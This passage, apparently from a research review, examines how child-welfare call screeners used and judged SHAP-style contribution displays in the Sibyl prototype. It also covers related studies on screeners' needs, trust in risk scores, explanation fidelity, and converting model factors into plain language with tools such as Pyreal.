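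The sandbox was a response to screeners' interest in "what if" questions, but the mock-up worried them. They thought colleagues might take it as advice about what to change in a family, or as an account of what causes abuse. They also noticed that it largely repeated the contribution display. They could imagine supervisors using it to review predictions and decisions, when there is more time to think about what a change in the score means.

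Screeners objected most strongly to being shown similar cases. Some had liked the idea in the interview, while others thought it would be too much to take in. The researchers hoped that seeing the model's record on comparable children would build trust. But the screeners said their profession discourages judging one family by another that looks similar, because it can lead to bias and self-fulfilling prophecies. If an agency once removed many children from a certain kind of family, seeing those removals encourages the next team to investigate similar families, which can lead to more removals.

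The way the mock-up chose its cases gives some support to this caution. The software weighted every factor equally when it searched for similar children. There were hundreds of factors, many of them near-duplicates from benefits records, so two children could match closely overall and still differ in the one respect that a screener would care about.

The researchers decided to keep similar cases out of any decision-making tool and left the display of them out of their formal study. County officials still thought the display could be useful after decisions were made, because reviewers had previously used such comparisons to justify unusual predictions. The officials wanted more detail about what had happened to each child, so the researchers replaced the first draft of the display with full timelines.

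Screeners found the global importance display intuitive, but they objected that both it and the factor distributions held too much information for a team in the middle of a decision. The objection to the factor distributions is unfortunate, because that display was the only one of the five designed to show how often authorities remove children with a given score. That rate is the plainest answer to the team that did not know what the score meant. The contribution display was also supposed to solve this problem, but it translates the score into a list of factors, and a screener could read the whole list and still think that a 15 means a 75 percent chance of removal.

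### Factor influence and model mechanics

Zytek and colleagues conclude that screeners had "almost no interest in learning about the model itself." In the university's account of the project, *Making machine learning more useful to high-stakes decision makers*, Zewe (2021) reports that screeners care more about how each factor influences a prediction than about how the model computes it. Kalyan Veeramachaneni, the study's senior author, told Zewe that such experts "don't necessarily want to learn what machine learning actually does."

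This does not fit well with the interviews, whose listed findings include a wish to know what steps the model takes. Zytek and colleagues acknowledge the exception, writing that interest in the model's inner workings came up only this once and that the screeners mostly wanted a broad overview.

The single request for the model's steps is hard to interpret. The interview was an open-floor session, so the request could have been one person's passing thought or something that half the room agreed with. The comparison was also uneven, because the researchers' published examples of what they offered include factor importance, "what if" answers and past cases, but not an account of how the model works. People can endorse a suggested idea more easily than they can come up with one, so one request may reflect more interest than it appears to.

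The screeners' comments on the mock-ups were mostly about timing. They said the global importance display belonged in training. A county that took "almost no interest" literally might leave the model out of its training, contrary to what these screeners suggested. Nobody listed global importance as helpful in the later simulated cases, but that doesn't settle much, because the researchers asked the question after each case, and a ranking that is the same for every child cannot help much with any one of them.

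The workings of a model include both general methods and facts about the particular model. There is little sign that screeners anywhere want to learn the methods, such as how LASSO penalizes weights or how SHAP averages over the orders in which factors are added. But they may still want to know which records the model uses, what outcome it predicts, how often it is wrong, and what information it lacks.

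*Understanding Frontline Workers' and Unhoused Individuals' Perspectives on AI* (2023) suggests that frontline workers can take a strong interest in this second part. It studied a county that ranks homeless people for housing with a score from 1 to 10. The model behind the score estimates the harm a person might suffer from homelessness, using stand-ins such as hospital visits and stays in jail. The county had published long technical reports about the model, but the workers who ran the assessments every day did not know how it weighed its factors. One said the developers had told a supervisor, "don't ask what's in the sausage."

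The researchers turned the technical reports into eight short comics, each about one stage of the model's design, such as its objective or its training data. They went through these one-on-one with 4 county workers, 5 staff of nonprofit services and 12 people who were or had been homeless. Each comic opened with a question about how the participant would design that part of the system, then showed what the county had done.

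The participants raised specific objections to the model, although some people in the county had doubted that anyone without AI expertise could give useful feedback on it. One county worker described a person who goes to the emergency room every week and then stops because he has moved into a tent. His health is probably worse, but the records now show fewer hospital visits. The same worker pointed out that outreach teams had become better at finding vulnerable people who never call for help, so the past cases in the training data no longer resembled the current ones. A data scientist would take both criticisms seriously, and making them requires no knowledge of algorithms.

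This does not show that workers would have asked about the model's design unprompted, because the researchers led them through every stage of it. The sessions averaged 108 minutes, while a screening team has about ten minutes for a case. Zytek and colleagues are therefore probably right that screeners want to hear about the child and not the model when deciding a case. But "almost no interest" goes well beyond the evidence if it describes what screeners want to know in general.

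### Ten concepts in Allegheny County

The Larimer County screeners had barely used the score they were commenting on, but screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, had worked with one since 2016. For *Why Do I Care What's Similar?*, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) visited Allegheny County twice over two weeks and discussed ten ideas for a better interface with 12 call screeners and supervisors. The interviews took place during working hours, so some participants did not finish, and for some ideas the researchers only wanted suggestions. The paper reports how many participants expected each of five ideas to be at least somewhat helpful.

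| Idea | Expected it to help |
|---|---|
| Let workers add or remove information and recompute the score | 8 of 8 |
| Point out factors that the worker may not have considered | 6 of 7 |
| List the factors the model used beside others it could not use | 6 of 8 |
| Show the outcomes of similar past cases | 6 of 9 |
| Give workers feedback on their own past decisions | 4 of 6 |

A few people in one office were reacting to sketches, so the difference between six of seven and six of eight means nothing. Their reasons are more informative than the counts.

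Like their colleagues in Colorado, the Allegheny screeners wanted to know which factors were behind a score and how much weight each carried. One supervisor asked how much weight the model gives to a family being on public assistance, compared with a family earning over $100,000. The question concerns both one factor's influence and whether the model is fair to poor families in general, so one child's bars could not settle it. Another screener asked where the data behind the score comes from. Here at least, screeners do not treat the influence of factors and the workings of the model as separate subjects.

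Screeners also wanted to see less of what they already knew. By the time they see the score, they have gathered the family's records and formed a view. One screener suggested showing only the unusual factors, those that affected the score but that workers would not normally consider. A standard contribution display sorts factors by the size of their contribution, so the top ones may well be facts the team has just discussed.

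Veeramachaneni told Zewe that screeners want to know why the model's prediction differs from their intuition. If a team expects a score of about 5 and gets a 17, the bars show why this child's score differs from the average referred child's, but not why it differs from the team's own estimate. The Allegheny sketch of overlooked factors came closer to explaining that difference, because it would appear only when the worker's assessment was far from the model's. To explain the difference properly, though, the software would need information about what the worker had already considered.

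All seven people who saw that sketch said its value would depend on how much detail it gave. One of its examples was that this was the mother's fourth referral, and a screener immediately asked what was in the reports. The screener explained that people in a feud sometimes report each other repeatedly, and the score climbs whatever the reports are about. A bar for "past referrals: 4" would correctly show how much the referrals raised the score, but the screener needs to read them to know whether they matter.

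Six of the nine Allegheny screeners saw some use in being shown similar cases, although the study takes its title from a supervisor's objection: "Why do I care what's similar? It's not this case." Supporters hoped that similar cases would make decisions more consistent between workers or provide evidence for a recommendation. Others feared, as the Colorado screeners did, that the comparisons would entrench bias.

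The two counties therefore disagree somewhat about the display that Sibyl's designers withdrew. Withdrawing it still seems a sensible precaution, since a biased decision would harm families rather than the screeners who would get the extra information. But neither study tested whether showing similar cases biases decisions.

Control over what goes into the score was the one idea with unanimous support. Like Sibyl's sandbox, it requires recomputing the score after someone changes the inputs. The Colorado screeners thought of these changes as hypothetical and worried about false conclusions. The Allegheny screeners wanted to make corrections, such as leaving out relatives who had died or had no part in the child's life, or discounting a father's jail sentence from ten years ago because he had since turned his life around.

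Zytek and colleagues saw no sign that their screeners wanted to correct the model. When the screeners thought it was wrong about a case, they discounted its score. That may be easier in a one-day exercise than after years of working with a score.

Two of the Allegheny screeners initially worried that they were not educated enough to make such changes or would make them in a biased way. As safeguards, the group proposed showing the supervisor both the original and the adjusted score and requiring the worker to explain each change in writing.

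Even with these safeguards, there is a serious objection to letting workers edit the inputs. A score is most useful when a team learns something from it that they did not already believe, but if a worker edits the inputs until the score looks reasonable, it only reflects her own opinion. The developers also used complete records to work out how often authorities remove children at each score, so a 12 that a worker has reached by deleting the father's history no longer corresponds to any known rate. Kawakami and colleagues leave open how much control workers could have before the score stops adding anything to their judgment.

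### Requests that bars cannot meet

A contribution display lists only what the model used, but some of the most useful information for a screener is about what it did not use. One Allegheny screener recalled a child with serious behavioral health diagnoses who got a low score. The child had been treated in another county, so the records were missing, and the agency screened the referral in despite the score. If anything, a contribution display would have made the problem worse by listing clear reasons for a score based on incomplete data.

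Some gaps are the same in every case, which makes them easy to address. For example, a line of text could remind Colorado teams that the score doesn't account for the current allegation. Detecting that a particular child's records are incomplete is much harder.

Kawakami and colleagues tried two ways of showing that a score might be unreliable. People responded poorly to a curve showing the range of possible scores. Some said they would just read off the peak, and one expected it to add confusion. They responded better to a note that the case was unusual, with reasons such as "no perpetrator listed," because it matched what screeners mean by uncertainty. But one supervisor said anyone could see that from the referral without a tool.

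The deepest mismatch is over what the model predicts. All five Allegheny workers who discussed this agreed that the model's definition of risk was fundamentally different from theirs. Some said they think about whether a child is safe over the coming days or months. The model predicts removal from the home within two years, and a child can be in danger without facing removal, or face removal without being in danger. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) describes the same gap between the outcome that decision-makers care about and the proxy that a model predicts. It adds that people need different explanations depending on their role and the decision they are making.

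Zytek and colleagues ruled out this problem for Larimer County by inferring from the model's purpose that its target was relevant. Kawakami and colleagues asked the workers, which is the better way to find out. Bars showing each factor's contribution cannot solve the problem, since every bar explains a predicted removal, but they might make it easier to notice. One Allegheny screener objected that a parent's involvement with mental health services should not count against the family if the parent is keeping up with treatment. With a display of contributions, the screener could at least see whether it did.

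Some requests have nothing to do with explaining a prediction. In the homeless-services study, a county worker asked why people had to retell their story to every new staff member when the computer could pass it on. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) cites research in which caseworkers valued software that summarizes case notes because it helped them tailor services to each client. It also describes growing calls for tools that help workers support clients, instead of tools that only predict what will happen to clients.

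For families with several past referrals, one Allegheny screener wanted a timeline of earlier scores to see how the score had changed as new information came in. The county could provide this without a new explanation method; it would only need to keep the old scores and show them.

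## How screeners used the bars in simulated cases

The screeners in Larimer County had preferred the contribution display after seeing only a mock-up. Zytek and colleagues then built a working version and asked 13 screeners to use it on simulated cases. The screeners called it helpful in nearly every case, but the study could not show whether it improved their decisions. Much of the trust they reported seems to have come from the model's predictions matching their own judgments.

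### The final display

The display is a table with one factor per row and the risk score, from 1 to 20, at the top. Each row contains, in order, a code for the factor's category (such as DG for demographics), a short description of the factor, its value for this child, and a bar whose length shows how much the factor contributed to the score. A red bar pointing right means the factor raised the score, and a blue bar pointing left means it lowered the score. Up and down arrows also show whether the factor raised or lowered the score.

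The researchers labeled the factors in the display "risk factors" and "protective factors" instead of "positive" and "negative." In machine learning, a positive contribution raises the output, but to a screener a higher risk of abuse is bad news.

By default, the table lists the ten factors with the largest contributions. One button shows the full list, which users can search by name or filter by category. Another splits the table into risk factors and protective factors, shown side by side. Users can also sort the rows by contribution in either direction and open the other displays from a sidebar.

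The limit of ten was a response to the study, in which participants saw all of the model's 400-odd factors. "Too many factors listed," one wrote. Many of those factors have a weight of zero, so hiding them doesn't change the total. But when small bars are hidden too, the ten that remain no longer add up to the difference between this child and the average. If sixty hidden factors each lower the log-odds by 0.01, they cancel a visible bar of +0.60. An extra row showing the sum of all other factors would solve this.

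The screen also has no column for the average value of each factor, which a reader needs to understand why "past referrals: 2" has a blue bar. *Lessons from Usable ML Deployments and Application to Wind Turbine Monitoring* (Zytek, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a later version of Sibyl that has an option to show averages.

### Seven cases each

The researchers first tried the tool on 12 data scientists and social scientists with no screening experience, so that they could fix obvious faults before taking up the screeners' time. They then tried it with the 13 screeners.

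Participants watched a short video about the tool and then worked through seven cases. Each case began with a risk score and a real narrative from a past referral, such as the teacher's call about Abby. Participants could explore the contribution display, the sandbox, global importance and the factor distributions. They then decided whether to screen the case in or out, and answered questions about their confidence, their trust in the prediction, how much the score had affected them and which displays had helped.

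To protect privacy, the researchers paired the real narratives with synthetic records. They generated these records with CTGAN, a program that learns the patterns in a set of records and produces new ones that resemble them. The referrals, placements and benefits listed next to Abby's story, for example, were generated this way.

At seven cases each, screeners completed 73 of a possible 91 reviews, and scientists completed 75 of 84. The table shows the share of reviews in which participants marked each display as helpful.

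| Display | Screeners | Scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions | 91.8% | 90.7% |
| Factor distributions | 20.5% | 8.0% |
| Sandbox | 16.4% | 22.6% |
| Global importance | 0% | 0% |

The screeners' 91.8 percent is 67 of 73 reviews, but only 13 people did those reviews, and someone who ticks the same box every time counts up to seven times. The lead over the other displays is too large for this repetition to explain, but a different group of 13 could have produced a noticeably different figure.

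The contribution display also had the advantage of being the first page to open. Zytek and colleagues suggest that screeners, who are used to deciding quickly, may not have had time for a second display. They add that the sandbox is only useful to someone who already has a "what if" question.

Politeness may also have contributed to the favorable feedback. Zytek writes in her thesis that open-ended requests for feedback tend to produce a generic "yes we like it," particularly from long-term collaborators, and these screeners had been working with the researchers for months. The study's question was less open to this problem because participants had to say which displays had helped, and they left most of the other boxes empty, but it still measured only their opinions of the display.

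The two groups rated the bars almost identically but used the model very differently. The scientists reported using it "a lot" or "a great deal" in 46.4 percent of cases, and the screeners in 15.6 percent. One scientist had "no idea what is going on in this case description" and deferred to the model completely. Another used the score to justify screening a case out without looking at all the factors in detail. People who call the bars helpful may therefore be weighing the score against other evidence or simply accepting it.

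The scientists presumably knew more than the screeners about data and models, but they seem to have deferred because they lacked knowledge of child protection. Experiments on lay participants may therefore exaggerate how closely screeners would follow a score. The comparison is rough, though, because it relies on people's own accounts of their behavior and the researchers were improving the tool between the two rounds. We also don't know whether the screeners' 15.6 percent was the right amount.

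### Why screeners trusted the model, or didn't

After each case, participants could write down what had made them trust the model more or less. The screeners gave 56 answers, 43 about predictions they trusted at least moderately and 13 about predictions they trusted a little or not at all. The researchers set aside three answers that did not fit the accompanying trust rating and sorted the other 53 by theme.

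| Trust | Reason | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| More | The score agreed with the screener's own view | 10 |
| More | Seeing the risk and protective factors | 8 |
| More | Specific factors on the list | 8 |
| More | More information or understanding in general | 6 |
| More | The number of risk or protective factors | 5 |
| More | The explanation agreed with the screener's own view | 3 |
| More | Details in the sandbox | 1 |
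| Less | The model left out a key fact | 3 |
| Less | The score disagreed with the screener's own view | 3 |
| Less | The model gave factors the wrong weight | 2 |
| Less | The information was confusing | 2 |
| Less | The screener wanted more information | 2 |

Agreement with the score was the most common reason for more trust, and agreement in general probably mattered more than the table suggests. The 2021 paper describes one group of eight answers as about "specific factors," while Zytek's thesis describes the same eight as cases in which the screener agreed that a factor was a risk or a protection. If the thesis's description is used, 21 of the 41 reasons for more trust were that the screener agreed with the score, the explanation or a factor.

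A screener who trusts the model more when it agrees with her can be partly justified, because the model may be more accurate in those cases. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the screener is right in 70 percent of cases, the model is right in 80 percent, and their mistakes are unrelated. They agree in 62 percent of cases, and the model is right in 90 percent of those. When they disagree, the model is right only 63 percent of the time.

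But this trust does little to improve her decisions. When she and the model agree, she would have made the same decision without the score. She discounts the model when they disagree, even though it is still right more often than she is in those cases, despite being less reliable than usual. Discounting it would be sensible if she were more accurate than the model, but she cannot tell from agreement alone which of them is more accurate.

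Agreement may have meant even less in this study. Unless the researchers matched the generated records to the narratives, a score that fitted a narrative did so largely by coincidence. One screener trusted a score because the children did not live with the alleged perpetrators, "which I would assume would reduce the risk score." That detail presumably came from the narrative, which the model does not use.

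In the five answers about the number of factors, screeners cited "very few risk factors" or "the lack of protective factors," as if every bar counted equally. These answers are also worrying because one long bar can outweigh a dozen short ones, and near-duplicate factors can represent the same family history with several bars. Limiting the list to ten rows may encourage counting, because a split of eight to two looks decisive.

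Only three answers explained less trust by citing something specific that the model might not have taken into account, which is a much better reason for overriding a score than a feeling that it "seems high." One screener wrote, "This is a case for law enforcement, not CPS" (child protective services). Another thought that the agency might already have dealt with the problem in an open case.

A correct explanation can also reduce trust in a model that is working properly. Zytek told Zewe that a screener who sees past referrals lowering a child's score may decide not to trust the model. That distrust would be mistaken, and the way the explanation was displayed would have caused it.

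Zewe reports that the contribution display generally increased screeners' trust. The study cannot establish this, because no group of screeners reviewed the same cases with the score alone. Trust was at least moderate in most of the reviews with a written answer, and many screeners gave the bars as a reason, but they might have trusted the score just as much without the bars.

### True of the case or true of the model

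Zytek and colleagues distinguish between an explanation's accuracy, meaning how well it holds for real cases the model has not seen, and its fidelity, meaning how correctly it describes the model. They conclude that screeners mostly wanted accurate explanations about the case in front of them. The thesis also suggests that accurate explanations may be more useful than faithful ones.

The evidence for this is weak. Screeners asked for fewer factors, familiar terms, and plain statements instead of "true" and "false." A display can meet all three requests without misdescribing the model. Nobody showed the screeners both an explanation faithful to the model and one truer of the case and asked which they preferred. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) similarly infers that fidelity to the model is the wrong goal because users in a care setting wanted explanations "linked to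 the care context and not to technical principles." But an explanation can be about care and still describe the model correctly.

Giving up fidelity would be dangerous. If Abby's display had a long red bar labeled "frequent bruises," it would show a good reason to worry about Abby but misrepresent the score, because the model has no information about her bruises. A team that believed the bar would think the score already reflected the allegation. The team might then give the allegation too little weight instead of considering it in addition to the score.

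Bars that make no sense to a screener can be the most informative. One participant objected that two parents' missing dates of birth appeared as a large blue bar, "which I can't imagine is protective." If the calculation was correct, the model lowered this child's score partly because those dates were missing. A display designed to match screeners' expectations would have hidden this.

Research on evaluating explanations calls an explanation plausible if it fits what people already believe. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a systematic review, warns against treating plausibility as correctness. If an explanation looks unreasonable, the fault may lie with the model or with the method that produced the explanation, and nobody can tell which by looking at it. A plausible explanation that is wrong may be worse, because nothing prompts the reader to question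 it. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) notes that it can deceive users into believing that the model follows a rationale that it does not. Since screeners' trust depended so heavily on agreement, their approval would be a poor test of whether a display is faithful to the model.

In her thesis, Zytek raises but does not answer the question of whether it is ever acceptable to hide or modify parts of an explanation. Her example is a model that uses as separate factors that a child is an infant and that the child has never been in juvenile detention. Screeners found this confusing because the first fact implies the second. Zytek reasons that if confusion like this discourages people from using a model that performs well, a modified explanation might lead to better decisions.

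Leaving out the bar about detention seems harmless as long as the full list is one click away and the total still adds up, but changing a bar's direction or inventing a reason would mislead the people responsible for the decision. Retraining the model without the odd factor would be better than hiding or altering the bar, although Zytek points out that retraining can sometimes make the predictions much worse.

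### The order of the bars

Users can sort the table to show either the protective factors first (ascending order) or the risk factors first (descending order). Zytek and colleagues suggest that the two orders might lead to different decisions about the same child because of availability bias, the tendency to give too much weight to information that is recent or easy to remember.

The researchers did not test the effect of bar order, and the theory does not clearly predict which order would lead to more investigations. Starting with the risk factors should make screeners more cautious if they remember the first bars best, but less cautious if they give more weight to what they read last.

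A simple test would show the same cases in both orders, assign the order at random, and compare how often people screen in. But it would need far more reviews than this study had. With 73 reviews split evenly between the two orders, and about half the cases screened in, only a difference of more than about 23 percentage points would be distinguishable from chance. A much smaller effect would still matter across thousands of referrals.

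The later version of Sibyl can arrange the bars in four ways: ascending, descending, side by side, or by size regardless of direction. Sorting by size avoids putting all the bars of one color first. But if the order affects decisions, letting each screener choose it could create a new inconsistency between teams that prefer different orders.

### What came after the prototype

The study recorded whether participants screened each case in or out. Because it used synthetic records and had no comparison group, it could not show whether the bars improved those decisions.

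Zytek and colleagues also had a principled reason for not measuring the quality of decisions. They assumed that the county's existing process was effective and wanted to support it without changing or partly automating it. This is understandable in such a sensitive field, but the bars cannot improve decisions if they never change them. They might still save time or make a decision easier to justify.

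Zewe reports that in 2021 the team planned to measure Sibyl's effect on decisions in real cases and then prepare to deploy it. By the time of Zytek's 2025 thesis, neither she nor her colleagues had evaluated Sibyl in a working agency. The obstacle in Larimer County was that someone had to commit to maintaining the tool, and the researchers had built it with React, a web framework that the county's IT staff did not know.

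Zytek responded by rebuilding Sibyl as a general system that developers can set up for new fields with little code. She configured it for the child welfare model again, sorting the factors into 13 categories and leaving out the similar cases. The thesis reports no new study with screeners.

The new evaluation took place at Iberdrola, an energy company, where the model predicts failures of wind turbine brake pads. Two analysts spent 40 minutes reviewing 20 turbines with the tool. Both gave the contribution display the top rating for usefulness, but they rated the pages on global importance just as highly, which no screener had marked as helpful. The analysts have days to make a decision, while screeners have minutes, and the analysts' job includes looking for trends across many turbines.

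The analysts acted more cautiously than their ratings suggested. Neither found anything in the tool convincing enough to send an urgent alert. One would not pass any of the explanations on to the engineers until people trusted the system more. Zytek had hoped that the bars would help analysts find the cause of a fault, but the analysts used them to check and understand the model. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that users care more about the case than about an explanation's fidelity to the model, since an unfaithful explanation is useless for checking a model.

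Zytek's experience with screeners also changed her view of how to evaluate such tools. Zytek, Wang and colleagues argue that formal user studies may not be an effective way to judge the benefits of a particular deployment, because they take up users' time and cannot capture the complexity of real decisions. For the turbines, they proposed running the tool for one to three months and comparing the company's usual performance measures with those from similar earlier periods. This comparison would be easier than an experiment but less conclusive, since other things can change between the two periods. It would also suit child protection less well, because predictions of removal within two years cannot be checked in three months.

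A randomized comparison would be more convincing, but supervisors in the child welfare project were uneasy about giving the tool to only half the screeners and withholding potentially valuable information from the rest. Their concern is reasonable if the bars help, but if the bars mainly make screeners more confident in what they already believed, the half without them would be better off. Larimer County did test the score itself despite this kind of uncertainty, in the trial that Grimon and Mills report.

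## Putting factors into plain language

Screeners who tried Sibyl seem to have had more trouble with the factors than with the bars next to them. *The Need for Interpretable Features* (Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues, 2022) attributes most of the screeners' confusion and distrust to the factors, not to the model or the type of explanation. That probably overstates how much of the distrust came from the factors, since only two of the twelve reasons screeners wrote for trusting the model less were that the information was confusing. But unclear factors are a good place to start, because an agency can often fix them without changing the model.

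### Wording, encoding and what the model learned

The researchers give several examples of confusing factors. One row gave the value FALSE for "role of child is sibling." The child's age appeared both as a number and in bands. Two parents' missing dates of birth lowered the score. Other rows were about the family receiving food aid, which seemed unrelated to the risk of removal. These examples have different causes, although they look alike.

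Some rows were badly worded. The prototype named a fact and marked it true or false, so a child without siblings would get the row "child has siblings: FALSE." Zytek reports in her thesis that one screener found this hard to interpret and wanted "a positive statement (e.g., no perpetrator named)."

Other rows showed data in the form developers had encoded it for the model. A linear model multiplies and adds numbers, so it cannot use a word such as "sibling." Developers replace the child's role with several yes-or-no factors, one for each possible role, a technique called one-hot encoding. If the child is the alleged victim, that factor is true and the others are false. It is better to combine these rows into "role of child: alleged victim" than to reword each one. A reader who sees "the child is not a sibling" instead of "role of child is sibling: FALSE" still has to look for the child's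 actual role in another row.

The age bands come from the same technique, and they also caused a problem in the sandbox. One of the scientists who tested it was unsure whether changing one factor would automatically change the related ones. If it does not, a user can mark the same child as both under one year old and nine years old.

The missing dates of birth are a different problem. The screener who could not imagine that they were protective had understood the row correctly but objected to what the model had learned. Parents whose dates of birth are missing may have had little contact with the agencies that keep the records, but users cannot confirm this from the display, and a new label would not make the pattern more sensible.

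| What the display showed | Cause of the confusion | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| "Child has siblings: FALSE" | Wording | "Child has no siblings" |
| "Role of child is sibling: FALSE" | Encoding | "Role of child: alleged victim" |
| Age as a number and in several bands | Encoding | One row for age |
| Missing dates of birth lower the score | What the model learned | Investigating or retraining the model |
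| Factors about food aid | What the model learned | Investigating or retraining the model |

### What makes a factor plain

Researchers often call for "interpretable features" without defining them. Zytek, Arnaldo and their co-authors found 106 papers in 19 leading journals and conferences that used this phrase or a close equivalent, and only 30 defined it, even briefly. Seven of the 30 defined them as features that people had chosen or designed, or similar features. The Colorado factors fit that definition, since people designed them and described them in ordinary words, but they still confused screeners. Zytek and colleagues therefore replace the single term with a list of properties, four of which matter most for a screening display.

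| Property | Meaning | Example without it | Example with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable | Uses only words and codes the reader knows | "M_miss_DOB" | "Mother is missing date of birth" |
| Human-worded | Phrased as the reader would naturally put it | "Gender is male: TRUE" | "Gender: male" |
| Understandable | Refers to something real that the reader can reason about | The logarithm of humidity | Age |
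| Meaningful | The reader has reason to think it is related to the outcome | Missing dates of birth, for a child's removal | Horsepower, for a car's top speed |

Human-worded factors are a subset of readable ones. For example, the final version of Sibyl has a row that counts "other adults on the referral who have ever received a screened out referral," with a further sentence explaining that the count includes only referrals more than two years old. A screener knows every word of this description but would never put it that way, and a team with ten minutes per case has little time to work out what it means.

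The long label has the advantage that a reader with the records could recompute the number from it. The taxonomy calls such factors simulatable. Shortening the label to "screened-out referrals of other adults" would make it easier to read but drop the two-year condition. A display could avoid this trade-off by showing the short label and giving the full definition when the user clicks on it.

The taxonomy also includes trackable factors, which a reader can trace back to the original records. In a cybersecurity project, analysts found the relevant server logs more useful than the statistics that the model computed from them. Similarly, the Allegheny County screener who saw that a mother had four referrals immediately asked what was in the reports. A link to the reports would have answered that question, which better wording could not do.

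Whether a factor is meaningful depends on what the reader believes more than on how it is worded. How relevant a factor seems can also differ greatly from how well it predicts removal. Zytek, Arnaldo and their co-authors recommend meaningful factors for screeners, who trust their existing process and mainly want to use the model to catch what they may have missed. Showing only factors that seem meaningful can conflict with that aim, because what a screener misses may be something she did not expect to matter.

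### Converting factors for display

The invented child from the worked example, an infant with two past referrals, can illustrate how the common conversions affect a row and its bar.

Developers often standardize numbers before training a model by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the values spread. If past referrals have an average of 4 and a standard deviation of 4, the child's two referrals reach the model as −0.5. Software converts this back to two referrals by multiplying −0.5 by 4 and adding 4. The bar does not change, because the original coefficient of 0.15 per referral becomes 0.60 per standard deviation, and 0.60 × (−0.5) is still −0.30.

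Few readers could make sense of −0.5 referrals, but the minus sign did show that the child had fewer than average. The taxonomy paper recommends converting standardized values back to their original units unless a value's relative position is meaningful. Relative position is always meaningful in a contribution display, so the converted row should include the average, as in "past referrals: 2 (average 4)."

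Rewriting a false statement as a negative one also leaves the factor's bar unchanged. "Child has siblings: FALSE" becomes "child has no siblings." But the records may not support the new sentence, because FALSE in government data may mean only that the county has no record of a sibling. "No siblings on record" is nearly as short, and it stays true even if the team knows of a brother who is missing from the database.

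Missing values should be flagged. A model cannot multiply a blank, so developers often fill in a value such as the average, a practice called imputation. If the child's number of past referrals were missing and the software filled in the average of 4, the bar would have a length of zero. A reader would reasonably conclude that the family had an ordinary history, when its history was unknown. The row should be labeled "past referrals: not recorded (average used)." In another of the projects behind the taxonomy, satellite operators asked for such a flag after a display had mixed real and filled-in readings.

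Of these conversions, only merging one-hot factors changes the bars. Suppose the invented model has a second age factor, for children aged 1 to 3, with a coefficient of 0.4, and 20% of referred children are in that group. The infant gets +0.90 for being under one, as before, and 0.4 × (0 − 0.2) = −0.08 for not being aged 1 to 3. Without merging, the display would list the −0.08 as a protective factor. Merging adds the two values into a single row, "age group: under 1," with a bar of +0.82.

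| | Infant | Two-year-old | Ten-year-old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 | +0.90 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| Aged 1 to 3 | −0.08 | +0.32 | −0.08 |
| Merged: age group | +0.82 | +0.22 | −0.18 |

The merged bars are also easier to interpret. The model adds 1.0 for an infant, 0.4 for a child aged 1 to 3 and nothing for an older child. These amounts average 0.18 across all referred children, and each merged bar is the amount for the child's age group minus 0.18. Merging doesn't change the total, so the bars still add up to the prediction. In a linear model, the merged bar is exactly what SHAP would give if it treated age group as one factor. In a more complex model, the two values can differ, but the total is still right.

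Zytek and her collaborators merged the age bands in Sibyl this way, but the final display still had two rows about age, one for the age range (under one year) and one for the age itself (0). Adding those two contributions as well would have left a single row.

The taxonomy paper also suggests adding up related counts, for example combining referrals for physical, sexual and emotional abuse into a total. This shortens the list but loses information. Suppose the model adds 0.30 for each physical abuse referral and 0.05 for each emotional abuse referral. A child with four physical abuse referrals and a child with four emotional abuse referrals would both have the row "past referrals: 4," but their bars would differ by 1.0, and the display would not explain why.

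### Automating the conversions

Common software libraries can encode data, and some can reverse the encoding, but they do not convert the explanations. *Pyreal* (Zytek, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents a system that does. For each conversion of the data, the system can store two matching conversions for explanations, one in each direction. For one-hot encoding, the conversion back to the original form adds up the contributions of the yes-or-no factors, as in the age example.

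A developer marks each conversion according to whether the model needs it, whether it helps the reader, or both. Pyreal then takes five steps:

1. It converts the record into the form that the explanation method needs.
2. It runs the method, such as SHAP, and gets a contribution for each factor.
3. It works backward through the conversions that made the data harder to read and undoes their effect on the contributions.
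4. It applies conversions that only help the reader, such as replacing a latitude and longitude with the name of a neighborhood.
5. It converts the values in the record in the same way, so that each bar appears next to the right value.

Some conversions cannot be undone. If the model received only the total number of referrals, no software can divide that total's contribution among types of abuse. In such cases, Pyreal stops converting the contributions and shows the values in the same form.

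Developers could instead treat the conversions and the model as one large model and explain that. One version of SHAP can do this, but Zytek notes that it can be slow and cannot take advantage of a simple model's structure. With either approach, developers still have to write the labels and choose the units, which requires asking the people who will read them what they find clear.

Doing the conversions by hand is error-prone. Zytek hired ten developers with two to eight years of machine-learning experience and asked each to produce nine plain-language explanations from three datasets. The work took nearly five hours on average, and eight of the developers made mistakes that significantly changed the results. Four, for example, left out a conversion that the model needed. Most of the faulty explanations looked reasonable, so a reader would have had no reason to doubt them.

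Another 17 people, most with little or no experience in machine learning, did the same task with Pyreal. They took 24 minutes on average, and only one made a mistake. The comparison favors Pyreal because its users received sample code that they barely had to change. The experienced developers' errors are the more important result for an agency that plans to build its own display.

Such errors also appear in published papers. *Improving Explanations* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2026) includes generated sentences explaining why a model expected phone customers to stay or leave. One sentence gives a customer's tenure as 6,487.79. The dataset counts tenure in months, so this customer would have joined more than 500 years ago. The value probably belongs to another factor, such as total charges. This mistake is easy to spot, but probably nobody would have noticed if the software had swapped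 two plausible numbers.

### What people thought of converted factors

To find out whether people prefer converted factors, Zytek recruited 94 people online and showed each ten SHAP explanations, five for predictions of California house prices and five for predictions of whether a student would pass a Portuguese class. Participants saw factors in the form the model used for one topic, such as a median income of 1.23, and converted factors for the other, such as a median income of $34,231. They rated the usefulness of each explanation from 1 to 5 and could write what made it more or less useful.

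| Participants | Number | Converted factors | Model's format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little data expertise, no real-estate experience | 28 | 3.06 | 2.40 |
| Data expertise, no real-estate experience | 36 | 2.73 | 3.01 |
| Real-estate workers (house prices only) | 30 | 2.88 | 2.72 |

The group sizes come from *Pyreal*. The thesis gives 13 for the first group, apparently by mistake, since the groups would then add up to only 79.

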